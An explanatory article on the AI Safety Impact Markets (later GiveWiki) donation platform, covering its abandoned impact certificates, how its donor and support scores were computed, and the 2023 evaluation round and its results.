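# AI Safety Impact Markets (later GiveWiki): the 2023 donation platform and its donor scores

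## From impact certificates to a donor ranking, 2021 to spring 2023

AI Safety Impact Markets was a website for people raising money for research and campaigning to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. They posted their projects, and donors recorded what they had given. The site's team recruited evaluators to judge what the projects had achieved. The site then ranked donors by how early and how much they had given to the projects that turned out well, so that people with money but little time could follow the highest-ranked donors. It first ran at impactmarkets.io and became AI Safety GiveWiki in autumn 2023.

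The team's announcement *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki* names GoodX as the company behind the platform. GoodX was a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Dawn Drescher, a software engineer with a long record in charity work, calls herself a cofounder of the platform in *The Retroactive Funding Landscape* (2023). Dony Christie and Matt Brooks were on the team by June 2022. Frankie Parise, whose role is unclear, is listed in the acknowledgments of a 2023 announcement.

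### Too small to vet

According to Drescher (2023), in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, large funders don't want to spend much more on checking a project than it would cost to fund it, so they pass over small ones. Funding small projects at random would not help, since the average one isn't good enough and easy money attracts fraudsters.

In a 2023 talk in Berlin and Warsaw, *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, Drescher pointed to the grants of Open Philanthropy, a very large foundation. For grants below $1 million, the total amount given starts to trail off, and below $50,000 the number of grants drops too. Venture capital firms have much the same trouble funding the first $100,000 of a start-up, and leave that stage to the founders' friends and family and to business angels, individuals who invest their own money early. Drescher wanted to organize the charitable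 equivalent of business angels because AI safety projects were by then struggling to raise even $2,000.

Her evidence for that is mostly personal. In the comments on *AI Safety Impact Markets* (2023), a copy of the talk posted on the forum LessWrong, she described people who lived on savings from earlier jobs or on small grants, or whose friends housed them. She presented this as a rough impression from her own circles. The pattern in Open Philanthropy's grants fits her explanation, but it would also fit a preference for established organizations.

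### Paying for results afterwards

The team's first answer to the gap, from 2021 on, was retroactive funding, which means paying or rewarding people for work once its results are visible. Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets: The Annoying Details* (2022) explains it with an invented malaria project. A founder needs $1 million to end malaria in Senegal, and success would be worth $5 million to the Senegalese. Foundations aren't interested, so private investors pay the $1 million and receive an impact certificate, a tradable claim to the credit for a defined piece of charitable work. Once the project has ended malaria in Senegal, a foundation buys the certificate for $5 million. If the founder had split the claim into 10,000 shares at $100, each would now bring its holder $500.

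Alexander argues that a foundation can pay more for a successful project than it cost, though less than its full benefit, and still save money because it doesn't pay for failures. Suppose there are many malaria projects that cost $1 million each, and one in four works and yields $5 million in benefits. A foundation that chooses projects itself spends an average of $4 million per success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million. At any price between $2 million and $4 million, both come out ahead. This gain depends entirely on the investor being the better judge. If everyone can already see that a project is good, the certificate only moves money to whoever bought it first.

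Drescher drew a similar boundary. Investors can earn little from projects with a better than 90% chance of success, and expensive projects are worth a foundation's time to vet beforehand. That leaves cheap, speculative projects by people whom the large funders don't know.

Drescher also estimated the benefit, in a part of the FAQ that she had not rewritten for the later design. Her model multiplied six guesses, including 1 to 20 times as much seed funding, a gain of 1 to 10 times from investors moving in different social circles, and another 1 to 10 times from economies of scale. The result was an improvement of 60 to 11,000 times over existing funding. She didn't greatly trust it, and she was right not to, because the gain ranges from nothing if every guess is at its low end to 300,000-fold if every guess is at its high end.

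The team tested the idea on a small scale in summer 2022, with a contest in which it bought the impact of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time.)

### Why the certificates went

By the time of the FAQ, Drescher had dropped certificates from the plans. The FAQ is dated 6 April 2023, but it uses the name GiveWiki, which the platform adopted only that autumn. She must have revised it later, so some of her account of the decision may be hindsight.

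One obstacle was the work founders had to do to issue a certificate. They had to define the project in some detail, name everyone who had contributed, and promise never to sell an overlapping claim. The team had earlier worked through an example of the difficulty, in which someone hands out 1,000 vegan leaflets at a London station. Some of the people persuaded might start leafleting themselves and want to sell their own certificates, and nobody could say how much of the credit for their leafleting was already claimed. Few founders would sort this out without a fairly firm prospect of money.

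The legal problems were worse. Alexander's lawyer had told him in 2022 that certificates were unregistered securities, which Americans may sell to accredited investors, roughly people earning over $200,000 a year. Alexander thought a market could operate legally in the US if it screened its buyers. Drescher found that broker-dealer rules also barred the platform from helping even accredited investors to coordinate, and she could find no expert on trades between countries. Settling the question for the US alone could easily cost more than $100,000 in legal fees, and the attempt might still fail.

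Hardly anyone wanted to be the final buyer. After months of outreach and several conference talks, the team had interested two funders, one of them Alexander. Both then lost most of their funding, because it was tied to the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. Investors pay for a certificate only if they expect somebody to buy it from them, so the mechanism has no purpose without final buyers. The lack of buyers also made the burden on founders harder to justify.

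Drescher also noted that claims on the platform's projects would be too small to trade often enough to support order books or futures markets. Most projects needed $10,000 to $100,000 to start, and even the most successful would rarely reach a total value of $1 million to $10 million. The platform never grew large enough to run into this problem.

### Scores now, dollars later

A three-phase plan replaced the certificates. In phase one, donors would earn only a score, computed from the size and order of their donations and how the projects were later evaluated. Any prizes from funders would be based on that score, and nobody could trade anything for dollars.

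Phase two would introduce impact credits, a play-money currency for donors with high scores. Drescher intended to start this phase at around 100 monthly active users. Credits would let proven donors act to some extent as evaluators, gradually shifting influence to them from the people with the prize money. In phase three, credits would trade for dollars. Governments and foundations could post standing offers to buy them, and profit-seeking investors would back early projects to earn credits and sell them.

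The model was the voluntary market in carbon credits. A certificate belongs to one project, whereas credits are interchangeable, like ounces of gold. Interchangeable credits would deal with the thin trading. They might also ease the legal trouble because, as Drescher noted, sellers of commodities don't have to register each project with the US securities regulator. But she had no legal basis yet for treating credits as a commodity, and phase three still needed the large buyers that the certificates had lacked. The new plan put off both problems until the platform had users.

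Drescher described the same phases, in nearly the same words, in a forum comment from before the renaming, so at least this part of the FAQ does not depend on the later revision. She was answering a reader who asked whether the site was still an impact market, since it looked like a fundraising platform. Drescher replied that she was used to a wide definition from economics. She compared phase one with Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts without letting them bet money and prefers the term "prediction aggregator" to "prediction market". By that standard, she said, her site was perhaps an "impact aggregator". She had considered a different name but thought it unwise to drop the word "market" and bring it back a year later, though the team did drop it a few months after her comment.

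The reader had a point, since the only transactions in phase one were donations. Donors could gain standing, and also a prize if a funder chose to offer one.

### Gambles that happen to come off

The most serious early objection was that a successful market could itself cause harm. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) made this argument in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* and credited the point to Ryan Carey.

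Their argument starts from the fact that a certificate can't be worth less than nothing. Backers profit if a project does good, but they lose the same stake whether it does nothing or ends in catastrophe, so they have reason to treat those two outcomes as equally bad. A certificate can therefore sell for a high price even when everyone, including its buyers, thinks the project will do more harm than good on average.

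In Alexander's example, the $1 million malaria project has a 25% chance of terrible side effects that cost $100 million. On average, the project then destroys about $20 million in value, so no careful charity would fund it. But an investor who puts in $1 million still expects a 75% chance of collecting $5 million, or $3.75 million on average.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried most about work on catastrophic risks from technology, where a project can backfire by publicizing dangerous information or speeding up a race between AI companies. The team had proposed a norm for buyers, later named the Impact Attribution Norm, under which a project earns no more credit than its prospects at the start justified. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that this safeguard would hold. Buyers would have to know the norm and want to follow it, and "buy impact that you like" is a much easier rule to spread. Careful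 buyers can't make up for careless ones, because the price depends on whichever future buyer will pay most. Even conscientious buyers will tend to think that a gamble that succeeded was safer than it was.

Readers of the post looked for ways to make investors bear the losses. One suggested that participants put up collateral, which a funder could destroy if the project proved harmful. Another objected that traders would move to an exchange that required none. Short selling would not work either. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of ending well and being worth $1 million, its certificates are worth $100,000 today, and anyone who bets on a lower price loses money on average. Readers and the team were more receptive to compulsory insurance against harm, but it would have to be in place when a project begins, when few founders are thinking about selling their impact.

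People who build an impact market might hope to sell the impact of having built it, and they too would lose little if the market did damage. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt wanted funders to pay for building a market only in advance. They thought, without much confidence, that launching one at that time would probably do more harm than good, and they asked that nobody do so without at least weak agreement in the effective altruism community.

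Drescher's team replied at length under the post. They wrote that they had spent June 2021 to March 2022 thinking about almost nothing but the downsides, and that giving up because of them would be like giving up self-driving cars because someone can tamper with street signs. Their marketplace was an ordinary web application, they said, and they could delete any certificate or switch off the server. They offered the two critics seats on a curation committee. They also argued that anyone with money and a Twitter following could already reward dangerous work, and compared the market to a bazaar that needs only enough security to make thieves prefer to sell elsewhere.

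A critic in the thread replied to that comparison that the bad incentive in retroactive funding acts on ordinary, well-meaning participants, not on a separate class of thieves who could be kept out. Most of these participants, the critic argued, would never have dealt in retroactive rewards if nobody had built a market. The critic seems right about this, because moderators can turn away a terrorist but would struggle to tell a promising research project with a hidden downside from one without.

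The contest gave the moderators a little practice in judging safety, at a scale where a few people could read every entry and the worst outcome was a bad essay. According to *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, the team's report on it, they spent a few extra hours on the safety of one article and decided that it was probably beneficial. They refused to reward another because they leaned slightly toward thinking it was harmful.

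In the FAQ, Drescher relied on similar defenses. She called the dangers mostly "black swan" risks, harmful but highly unlikely, and was confident she could prevent them on her own platform by moderating everything. She also conceded that the norm might not work reliably, that evaluators could make predictable mistakes, and that the longer they waited, the more likely they were to see only how well a project had gone. A commenter asked whether she would still call the risks highly unlikely if the effort became extremely influential. Her assurance covered only the small site she controlled, while the question was about a world in which others had copied the mechanism.

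Replacing certificates with scores removed part of the problem, because donors could no longer sell a lucky gamble to the highest bidder. In theory, evaluators could also give a harmful project a negative value. *Impact markets made concrete*, a later proposal from Manifund, another charitable funding platform, relies on a related safeguard. It lets traders spend their profits only on further donations, so people who care mainly about impact have no reason to back something they believe is harmful. Drescher, however, wanted a substantial number of her donors to turn giving into a full-time job, making small, clever donations and winning the money back several times over in prizes. A donor living on prizes would be in much the same position as the investor in Alexander's example. They would earn income from the gambles that paid off, while the ones that did harm would at worst lower their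 score.

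## How listings, donations and donor scores worked in 2023

### Listing a project

Drescher estimated in the FAQ that listing a project would take a founder about five minutes. The founder had to enter only a title and a place where people could send money, such as a PayPal or Stripe page. The description could take any form, so a founder who had already applied to a foundation could paste in or link to that application. Drescher hoped this would save founders from rewriting the same proposal for every funder. Donors could ask questions on the project's page, and everybody could read the answers.

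Drescher's ideal project had an end and produced something an evaluator could inspect afterwards, such as a paper or a book. Whole organizations could also sign up, but she expected evaluators to undervalue them, because outsiders see little of an organization's daily work and nothing of what it may achieve later.

In November, *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* (Drescher, 2023) counted 106 projects that were publicly visible and raising money. Projects were included only if they had a payment link. A reader on LessWrong had looked up Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum, and found that it was missing from the platform's front-page table, although its support score (the number behind the platform's recommendations) was 208, close to the top. The team replied that the table showed only projects with a payment link unless the visitor chose to see all of them, and that it had found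 no donation page for Lightcone. The team still owned the listing, as a stopgap, and offered to hand it over. Drescher had also posted some other projects and then transferred them to their founders, so a listing doesn't prove that a founder went looking for the platform.

### Registering a donation

Donors sent money directly to the project. Afterwards they could register the gift on the project's page, giving its date, its value in dollars at the time and, optionally, a "recommender", which could be the platform's own ranking, another donor on the site, or the donor's own research. The recommender was the only part of a donation record that connected a gift to the platform's influence. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* (Drescher, 2023) asked readers who had followed the ranking to select it as their recommender so that the team could track its impact.

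In spring 2023 the team told donors that the charity had to confirm each entry. By autumn the charity instead received a notice and could veto an incorrect entry. Either check would catch a donor who invented a gift, as long as the charity paid attention, but not a donor and a charity who invented one together.

Donors could not make a gift conditional on other people's gifts. Someone with $1,000, for example, might like a project that made no sense with less than $10,000. In the FAQ, Drescher described a feature she had not yet built that would let donors pledge money and notify them all once the pledges reached the target. She offered to give it higher priority if users asked for it.

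Each listing had an end date, which the founder could move if the work took longer than planned. After that date, the project could apply for evaluation. Evaluators then examined the artifacts and gave the project a number for its impact relative to other projects.

### The donor score

To turn evaluations into donor scores, Drescher explained, the platform first calculated each donor's contribution to a project as a fraction, here called the donor's share. It then multiplied the share by the project's evaluation and added up the results:

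donor score = sum over all projects of (donor's share in the project × project's evaluation)

Donors received a larger share if they gave more or were earlier in the order of donations. The time between donations had no effect, so the second donor to a project counted as second whether they gave a day or a year after the first.

Drescher's posts do not give the exact weighting, but in a November comment she told a reader that all projects "discount donations at the same rate". The discount was therefore the same for a project that needed $5,000 as for one that needed $500,000, although extra money usually does less good once a project has what it needs. She had tried to account for this by setting a funding goal of around $100,000 per project and discounting donations beyond it ten times as sharply, but the results changed too little to justify the added complexity.

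She also thought any such correction would be flawed because the platform had no complete lists of donations. A project with poor records would have looked more in need of money than it was, which would have given founders a reason to keep poor records.

The talk *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* gives an example with two invented projects, each with three donors. Alex gives to Antiviral Algae first, Avery gives second, and Ash gives third but gives a lot. Ryan gives early to Rainwater Refinement, River gives a lot, and Rowan is in between. The evaluators later award Antiviral Algae 200 points and Rainwater Refinement 100. The shares in this table are illustrative and do not come from the talk.

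| Donor | Project | Illustrative share | Project's evaluation | Donor score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alex | Antiviral Algae | 0.35 | 200 | 70 |
| Avery | Antiviral Algae | 0.15 | 200 | 30 |
| Ash | Antiviral Algae | 0.50 | 200 | 100 |
| Ryan | Rainwater Refinement | 0.40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rowan | Rainwater Refinement | 0.20 | 100 | 20 |
| River | Rainwater Refinement | 0.40 | 100 | 40 |

Ash comes first and Alex second, as in the talk. Ryan has a larger share in Rainwater Refinement than Alex has in Antiviral Algae, but scores 30 points less than Alex because the evaluators rated Alex's project twice as highly. If Alex and Ryan were the same person, their combined score would be 110, which is higher than Ash's. On the real site in spring 2023, a score above 200 put a donor firmly in the top ten.

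Because the score is a sum, successful projects raise it, but projects evaluated at zero don't lower it. If one donor backs five good projects, and another takes the same shares in those five but also funds 95 failures evaluated at zero, they get the same score. Only a negative evaluation, for a project that did harm, could lower a score.

Drescher's argument for why evaluators should ignore a project's cost partly addresses this. She argued that donors who overpaid had already lost the chance to use the money better, so a lower score would count the same mistake twice. This holds for donors with equal budgets, since money they spend on failures can't go to successes. It is much weaker when one donor has a thousand times as much to give as another, because the richer donor can fund both.

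### From donors back to projects

Donor scores reflected donors' past records, but people who wanted advice needed to know about projects that were still raising money. The platform therefore calculated a support score for each project from its donors' scores and how large and early their donations were. A project could rank highly before anyone had evaluated it if donors with good records had backed it.

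In the FAQ, Drescher advised founders to first bring in donors who already trusted them and have them register their gifts, and then to approach a highly ranked donor in their own field. She thought an animal rights project might benefit more from an animal rights donor ranked eighth than from an AI specialist ranked first, because other animal rights donors would be more likely to follow someone who shared their concerns.

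Donors who needed advice could filter the projects by tag and pick those with the most support from top donors. They could also directly follow a few top donors whose values they shared.

The support score weighted donors by their rank, counted from the bottom. Drescher explained this in December to a reader puzzled by the results. If three donors have scores of 10,000, 100 and 10, their weights are 3, 2 and 1. The top donor therefore has half the combined weight, compared with about 99% if the platform had used the scores themselves.

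Drescher made this choice to limit the influence of rich donors. She assumed that a few people hold a very large share of wealth, and she doubted that expertise is as concentrated or that it tracks wealth that closely. In December, 92 donors had scores above zero, so the top donor had a weight of 92, the next had 91, and a donor in the middle of the list had about half the top weight.

That was a strong correction, and it lost some information, because a donor far ahead of everyone else gained no more over the runner-up than a donor who led by a single point. Wealthy donors also kept one advantage, since the size of a gift still counted separately in the support score.

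### The drop after the 22nd project

If one donor had more than 90% of the influence on a project's support score, the platform ignored that donor. Drescher thought this usually meant there was too little data to score the project, and she did not want one person to decide a recommendation.

The rule had a large effect on the ranking Drescher published in December. By her count, 33 projects had a support score above zero after rounding. The top 22 all had between 186 and 213 points, and scores fell steeply after that. A reader asked whether the drop was due to an important donor having given to all of the top 22 projects and none of the others.

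Drescher had gone through the projects on both sides of the gap and thought the 90% rule was the cause. Many projects further down had a gift from one donor with a high score and little else. That donor's influence came to more than 90%, so the platform ignored it and the project lost nearly all its support. Top donors were more likely than others to have their influence ignored, because their gifts carried the most weight.

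For example, suppose a top donor contributes 92 points of support to a project and everyone else contributes 8. The top donor has 92% of the influence, so only the other donors' 8 points count. If another donor then registers a gift worth 3 points, the top donor's share falls to about 89%, all the points count, and the project's support jumps from 8 to 103.

The gap after the 22nd project is therefore poor evidence that the 23rd was much worse. Drescher told readers that a low score might well be undeserved, and she asked people who had given to such projects to register their donations. The platform could have avoided the gap with a gradual limit, such as capping a donor's influence at some percentage instead of removing all of it.

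### Hindsight and lucky gifts

The platform didn't require donors to risk their reputation by registering a gift before anyone knew how the project would turn out. In the talk *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, Drescher invited donors to import old donations "to get a higher donor score" and offered to enter long lists for them. In the spring, the team had planned to eventually limit imports to donations from the past month, but in December Drescher was still inviting donors to send in their records in bulk.

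Importing past donations let the new site score donors before newly listed projects had ended and evaluators had reviewed them. An old gift can also be evidence of foresight if the donor made it when few others were interested. But donors chose which gifts to register, and by then they often knew which charities had done well. Someone who had given to thirty projects could register only the three best and appear to visitors to have backed only successful projects.

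Selective registration affected a donor's score less than the impression it gave. Leaving out a donation could raise the score only if the project was harmful, because an ordinary failure added zero. Even complete records would not have separated foresight from frequent giving. For that, the team would also have needed a different formula, perhaps one that divided the score by the total amount the donor had given.

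Missing records could also distort the order of donations. If a project's real first donor never registered, the next donor appeared to be first and earned the larger share.

Another weakness is that the scoring was circular. When evaluators rate Antiviral Algae highly, Ash rises in the donor ranking, and Ash's gift to Antiviral Algae then carries more weight in that project's support score. Drescher's description of the method mentions no step that would prevent this. If evaluators had already rated a project, part of its support score would just reflect their own opinion. The score was more informative about projects that nobody had rated yet.

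Donor scores could also be only as good as the evaluations behind them, and Drescher acknowledged that the scores would still reflect the evaluators' biases. She planned to recruit later evaluators from the top donors, which she expected to make the system more meritocratic. But this could also preserve the original biases, since donors reached the top by backing projects the first evaluators liked.

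Drescher worried more about luck. In the FAQ she imagined a donor who makes a substantial first gift to an exceptional project. Her example was Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, a philosophical research program that she rated very highly. After being right only once, this donor might stay at the top of the ranking for many years, until others accumulated comparable scores. She thought this unlikely, but the team was trying out two variants of the score.

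One variant of the score counted only the order of donations, not their size. Every project has a first donor, so being first would be less remarkable, and a large budget would bring no advantage. But a donor could give $1 to each new project and be the first donor to all of them. The standard score guarded against this by treating a large gift as a sign of confidence.

The other variant counted only donations from the past year. This would have excluded old lucky donations and most of the imported history. But evaluators can rate a project only after it finishes, so a donor who backed two years of research would have earned nothing, while one who backed a weekend event could have been rewarded within months. In November Drescher was still describing a donor score based on both size and earliness. The switch to ranks in the support score dealt with part of the problem, because even a large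 lead over the next donor then counted as only one rank.

### What a high score earned

The main reward for registering a gift was influence over the platform's recommendations. The platform called donors who registered gifts for this reason "project scouts", or regrantors. Drescher told them that some of her friends gave up to $100,000 a year and had little time for research, so a scout's gift of $100 might direct $100,000 from people who trusted the scout's judgment. This best case required followers who had not already decided where to give and who would act on what they saw.

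The other reward was the hope of prizes. Drescher wanted large funders to give top donors either cash or a budget to pass on to projects of their choice. She argued that a funder would get a proven grantmaker's services for free, and that the prospect of a prize would attract more people to the ranking. Funders who disagreed with the evaluators could rate the projects themselves and receive their own donor ranking. In the spring, however, she told a reader that prizes would basically be follow-on donations. These would have given top donors more money to direct but no income, which doesn't fit well with her hope that some donors could make a living from prizes.

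Drescher also considered the risk that a funder could promise a prize, wait for donors to do the work and then keep the money. She advised donors not to rely on new funders without a record of paying, and suggested that funders start with small prizes or put the money in escrow. Funders might also each wait for another to reward the projects that everyone agreed were good, leaving those projects unrewarded. She called this the "Retrofunder's Dilemma" and considered it a distant problem.

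It was distant because the prizes did not exist yet. Drescher wrote that as of early 2023 "we're not there yet", but that donors might as well start building up their scores. In posts in November and December, she again urged donors to register their gifts, but the incentive she offered was the chance to direct other people's donations. Neither post mentions a prize, and there is no sign that a funder paid one that year.

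## The evaluators and the third evaluation round, autumn 2023

Every donor score on the platform rested on the judgments of its evaluators, and so, indirectly, did the recommendations.

### The price of undoing a book

In the FAQ, Drescher gave evaluators a fairly modest job. If a project was a book, they would mostly check that the author had written it and seemed to have put some effort into it. They would not have to do their own research on which causes matter most.

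To get a number, they would imagine that the book didn't exist and ask themselves how much they would pay to make it exist. If the book was harmful, they would imagine a fairy who could undo it and ask themselves how much they would pay her. This gives the scale a natural zero, with negative values for harmful work.

The answer depends on the evaluator's values as well as on the book. Drescher accepted this and hoped that in controversial cases the judgments of several evaluators would average out. She also wanted evaluators as a check on donors, who can be good at picking successful projects and still have bad ethics. Even once top donors did most of the judging, evaluators would stay on to stop amoral donors from taking over.

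The test works best for finished pieces of work, so Drescher expected whole organizations to be undervalued. But most of the projects in the third round were organizations, or ventures with no obvious end, such as a podcast.

### Ten recruits and two methods

Earlier rounds had three evaluators, who could compare notes on a call. For the third round, Drescher and her team recruited ten more people: Steven Kaas, Dima Krasheninnikov, Linda Linsefors, Mikhail Samin, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, Konrad Seifert, Imma Six, Magdalena Wache, and two who go by Gurkenglas and Plex. Some of them turned out not to have time, and Drescher, Brooks and Parise may have helped out. Part of the discussion took place under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who said what, so Drescher named everybody to make individuals harder to identify, which means the list doesn't show how many people did the work.

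The team picked projects that were on the site and accepting donations. It roughly estimated their annual budgets to be in the five or lower six digits. Evaluators looked mainly at work from 2023, to keep the results relevant to the projects' current work. If a project had produced too little that year, the team allowed older work.

Evaluators scored individual outputs, such as papers and hackathons, for quality and for impact. They also divided 1,000 credits among whole projects. The team used both tasks so that it would have a fallback if one failed.

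Output scores are hard to compare if one evaluator marks more harshly than another, so Drescher used a reference video, *AI Takeover Does Not Mean What You Think It Means*, from the project The Inside View. If one evaluator gave the video half as many points as everyone else, Drescher could scale up that evaluator's other scores.

The instructions called the 1,000 points "impact credits", although they were unrelated to the currency planned for phase two. Elsewhere Drescher called them wiki credits. Evaluators had to divide them in proportion to each project's impact and treat a project's last credit as worth the same as its first. The team then averaged the credits for each project, multiplied the average by the number of evaluators and normalized the results, so that a project wouldn't lose out when an evaluator recused themselves. The team evidently expected some evaluators to have ties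 to the projects, but Drescher doesn't say who recused themselves or from which projects.

Evaluators also had to ignore how much an output had cost and, since it already existed, how difficult it had been to produce. They had to consider whether somebody else would have produced something equivalent anyway. They had to judge a project by its expected value at the start, so that a bad project couldn't score highly through luck.

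These rules made the job much harder than the one described in the FAQ. Anyone can check that a book exists, but an evaluator following these rules had to imagine what the world would look like without it, or how promising it seemed before anyone wrote it, while already knowing how the project turned out.

Because of the rule about cost, credits measured a project's total impact, not its impact per dollar. Drescher's reasons for the rule were that donors who overpay have already suffered for it and that the team had no cost data, though it might ask for some next time. A project that spent $200,000 a year and one that spent $10,000 could both qualify, and if they used their money equally well, the larger one should have received twenty times as many credits. The top and bottom of the final table differed by about that factor, so differences in budget alone could in principle explain the gap.

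### What came back

After eight weeks, the output scores had failed because there were too few evaluators for the number of outputs. Only ten outputs had more than one evaluation, and only two of those had more than two.

AI Safety Support and AI Safety Events were far ahead of everyone else on these scores, but each score was based on the opinions of only one or two people. With so few opinions to average, a single very high estimate was enough to decide the ranking. AI Safety Events had organized gatherings at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. One evaluator used a quantitative model to estimate that a social event there had been about 300 times as impactful as the reference video. The estimate for an unconference, a meeting whose participants set the program, was even higher.

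Drescher attributed the lead largely to the optimizer's curse. When people make many noisy estimates and pick out the highest, it tends to be too high, because an estimate with a large upward error is more likely to rank first. She set the output scores aside and used the credits. She wrote that in the next round the team would use only credits and at most list a few outputs for evaluators who didn't know a project.

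| Rank | Project | Credits | Share of all credits |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | FAR AI | 1,768 | 16.3% |
| 2 | AI Safety Events | 1,457 | 13.4% |
| 3 | Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR) | 842 | 7.8% |
| 4 | AI Safety Support | 695 | 6.4% |
| 5 | Center for the Study of Existential Risk | 607 | 5.6% |
| 6 | Rational Animations | 601 | 5.5% |
| 7 | Campaign for AI Safety | 579 | 5.3% |
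| 8 | AI X-risk Research Podcast | 566 | 5.2% |
| 9 | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 490 | 4.5% |
| 10 | Pour Demain | 481 | 4.4% |
| 11 | Alignment Jam | 476 | 4.4% |
| 12 | The Inside View | 466 | 4.3% |
| 13 | EffiSciences | 415 | 3.8% |
| 14 | Center for Reducing Suffering | 397 | 3.7% |
| 15 | Modeling Cooperation | 233 | 2.1% |
| 16 | QACI | 158 | 1.5% |
| 17 | AI Objectives Institute | 151 | 1.4% |
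| 18 | Virtual AI Safety Unconference | 142 | 1.3% |
| 19 | Alignment Plans | 131 | 1.2% |
| 20 | AI Safety Ideas | 105 | 1.0% |
| 21 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 96 | 0.9% |

FAR AI, a research organization, and AI Safety Events together received 30% of the credits. AI Safety Events was still left out of the recommendations because the platform had too little data on its donors.

The two projects whose output scores Drescher distrusted came second and fourth on credits. This isn't independent confirmation of those scores, because the same pool of people supplied both sets of numbers. An evaluator who had just estimated that one party was worth 300 videos would probably remember that estimate when dividing the credits. Drescher also didn't publish how many people had rated each project or how much their ratings differed, so readers can't tell whether a difference like that between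 842 and 695 is meaningful.

### What the evaluators wrote

Drescher published a selection of the evaluators' comments, which are more informative than the numbers. Several evaluators were judging things they had used themselves. One had repeatedly found out about opportunities through AI Safety Support's Slack workspace. Another had attended the unconference and found it valuable for meeting people already in AI safety, but not for bringing new people into the field. Drescher suspected that an interview with Jan Leike on the AI X-risk Research Podcast was popular partly because most evaluators had already watched it.

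CEEALAR, also known as the EA Hotel, came third, although one evaluator thought its direct outputs weren't "particularly impressive". Its indirect effects seemed very good but hard to measure. One evaluator worked a little better knowing they would have a place to live if they couldn't find a job. An outsider would not have found this benefit in an annual report, and only projects the evaluators knew could get credit for benefits of this kind.

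For other projects, the evaluators had little evidence. One liked AI Safety Ideas, a website, but had never heard of anyone working on an idea they had found there. The evaluator couldn't find a successful project on the site whose success wasn't due to Alignment Jam, a series of hackathons, but supposed there were some, since the person behind the site wouldn't have worked on it otherwise. Nobody had time to work out which of the two projects had helped the other.

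At least one evaluator clearly applied the rule about what would have happened anyway. The Center for Reducing Suffering had released an audiobook of a 2022 book, and the evaluator counted only the little that the recording added to the printed version.

### No room below zero

FAR AI ranked first, but the comments on it are lukewarm. One evaluator was excited about a paper on pretraining language models with human preferences, but worried that it added little to what OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have published anyway. A paper on training with language feedback got the same verdict. An evaluator worried that a third paper, on using such feedback to improve the code that models write, had done harm by advancing AI capabilities.

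It's hard to see how the credits could have recorded this last worry. In the FAQ's test, an evaluator could have paid the fairy to undo the paper, and the payment would have counted against FAR AI. An evaluator with 1,000 credits to hand out could apparently only give FAR AI fewer of them. Negative credits were arithmetically possible, since an evaluator could give one project minus 200 and the others a total of 1,200, but the instructions that Drescher quoted don't mention them, and all 21 published totals are positive. Without negative credits, a project that had done serious harm would have received zero, the same as one that had done nothing.

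Certificates had the same floor, and *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* objected to them for that reason. Donor scores could have removed the floor because a score, unlike a certificate, can go down. The third round gave up that opportunity, probably unintentionally. The issue was relevant to more than one project. An evaluator of a documentary on s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale, worried that discussing them in public can easily backfire if done badly.

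The credits also don't measure how good the projects were overall, because each evaluator had a fixed budget of 1,000 credits and would have handed out all of them even if every project had been mediocre.

### A reader asks what the ranking means

The commenter calebp was very confused about how the results should change their views, and asked whether the published comments covered the main reasons for a project's score, giving AI Safety Support as an example. The comments on that project consist of praise for the Slack workspace and a remark that its page of links was the best available but could be better organized and more up to date. A reader can't tell from them why the project received 695 credits.

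Drescher didn't answer that directly. She advised against focusing too much on the credits, which were there because the ranking "has to bottom out somewhere". The credits gave donors a track record, and the ranking of projects was better understood as those donors' level of endorsement, weighted by their records. She then quoted the evaluators' instructions and stressed that the credits were retrospective, so they did not measure what an extra dollar would do now.

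This description of the design is fair, but the credits mattered just as much, because any error in them carried over into the donor scores, where it was harder to see.

As a concrete case, calebp asked whether it was reasonable to conclude that FAR AI had been about as impactful as AI Safety Events over the last year. Drescher said yes, except that the events had taken place in 2022. AI Safety Events had been on a break earlier in 2023, and the team had widened the time window for it. The top two totals in the table therefore cover largely different years. They also imply that a research group's output was worth about as much as two conferences, and the published comments offer little support for that.

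### Guesses against guesses

That autumn, a researcher raised a more basic objection in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Drescher's talk. The researcher had lived on savings and small grants before working with MATS, a program that trains people for AI safety research. The researcher doubted that anyone understood the field well enough to build an evaluation system fit for this purpose.

The objection concerned technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. The researcher argued that the most important work in this field is new, non-obvious and brings a solution closer, but that nobody can reliably identify it. Most other useful results, such as training more researchers, matter only if they make such work more likely. Even if Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, spent two weeks on every project, he could not provide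 the reliable feedback required, the researcher said. Hindsight would help a little, but evaluators would still be checking a guess made with very little understanding against one made with slightly more. The system would then seem to work because people's later guesses would agree with their earlier ones.

The researcher also thought such a system would favor the wrong projects. Funders already reward incremental work that reliably produces something to show, and another system that did the same would draw people away from riskier and more important ideas and push the field further in the direction it was already going. The researcher suggested rewarding donors who had backed projects whose results changed other donors' minds. Another commenter proposed separate scores for different aims, such as preventing extinction and preventing extreme suffering, since the answer to a single philosophical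 question could change a paper's value by orders of magnitude.

Drescher replied that her evaluators were roughly on par with existing funders and that her system could handle more projects. She said that Open Philanthropy also looks at visible track records and can't reward someone's talent for introducing the right people to each other at conferences if nobody has noticed it. She also said that the platform wasn't drawing people away from better research, because they would usually go back to jobs in industry if their projects failed to raise more money.

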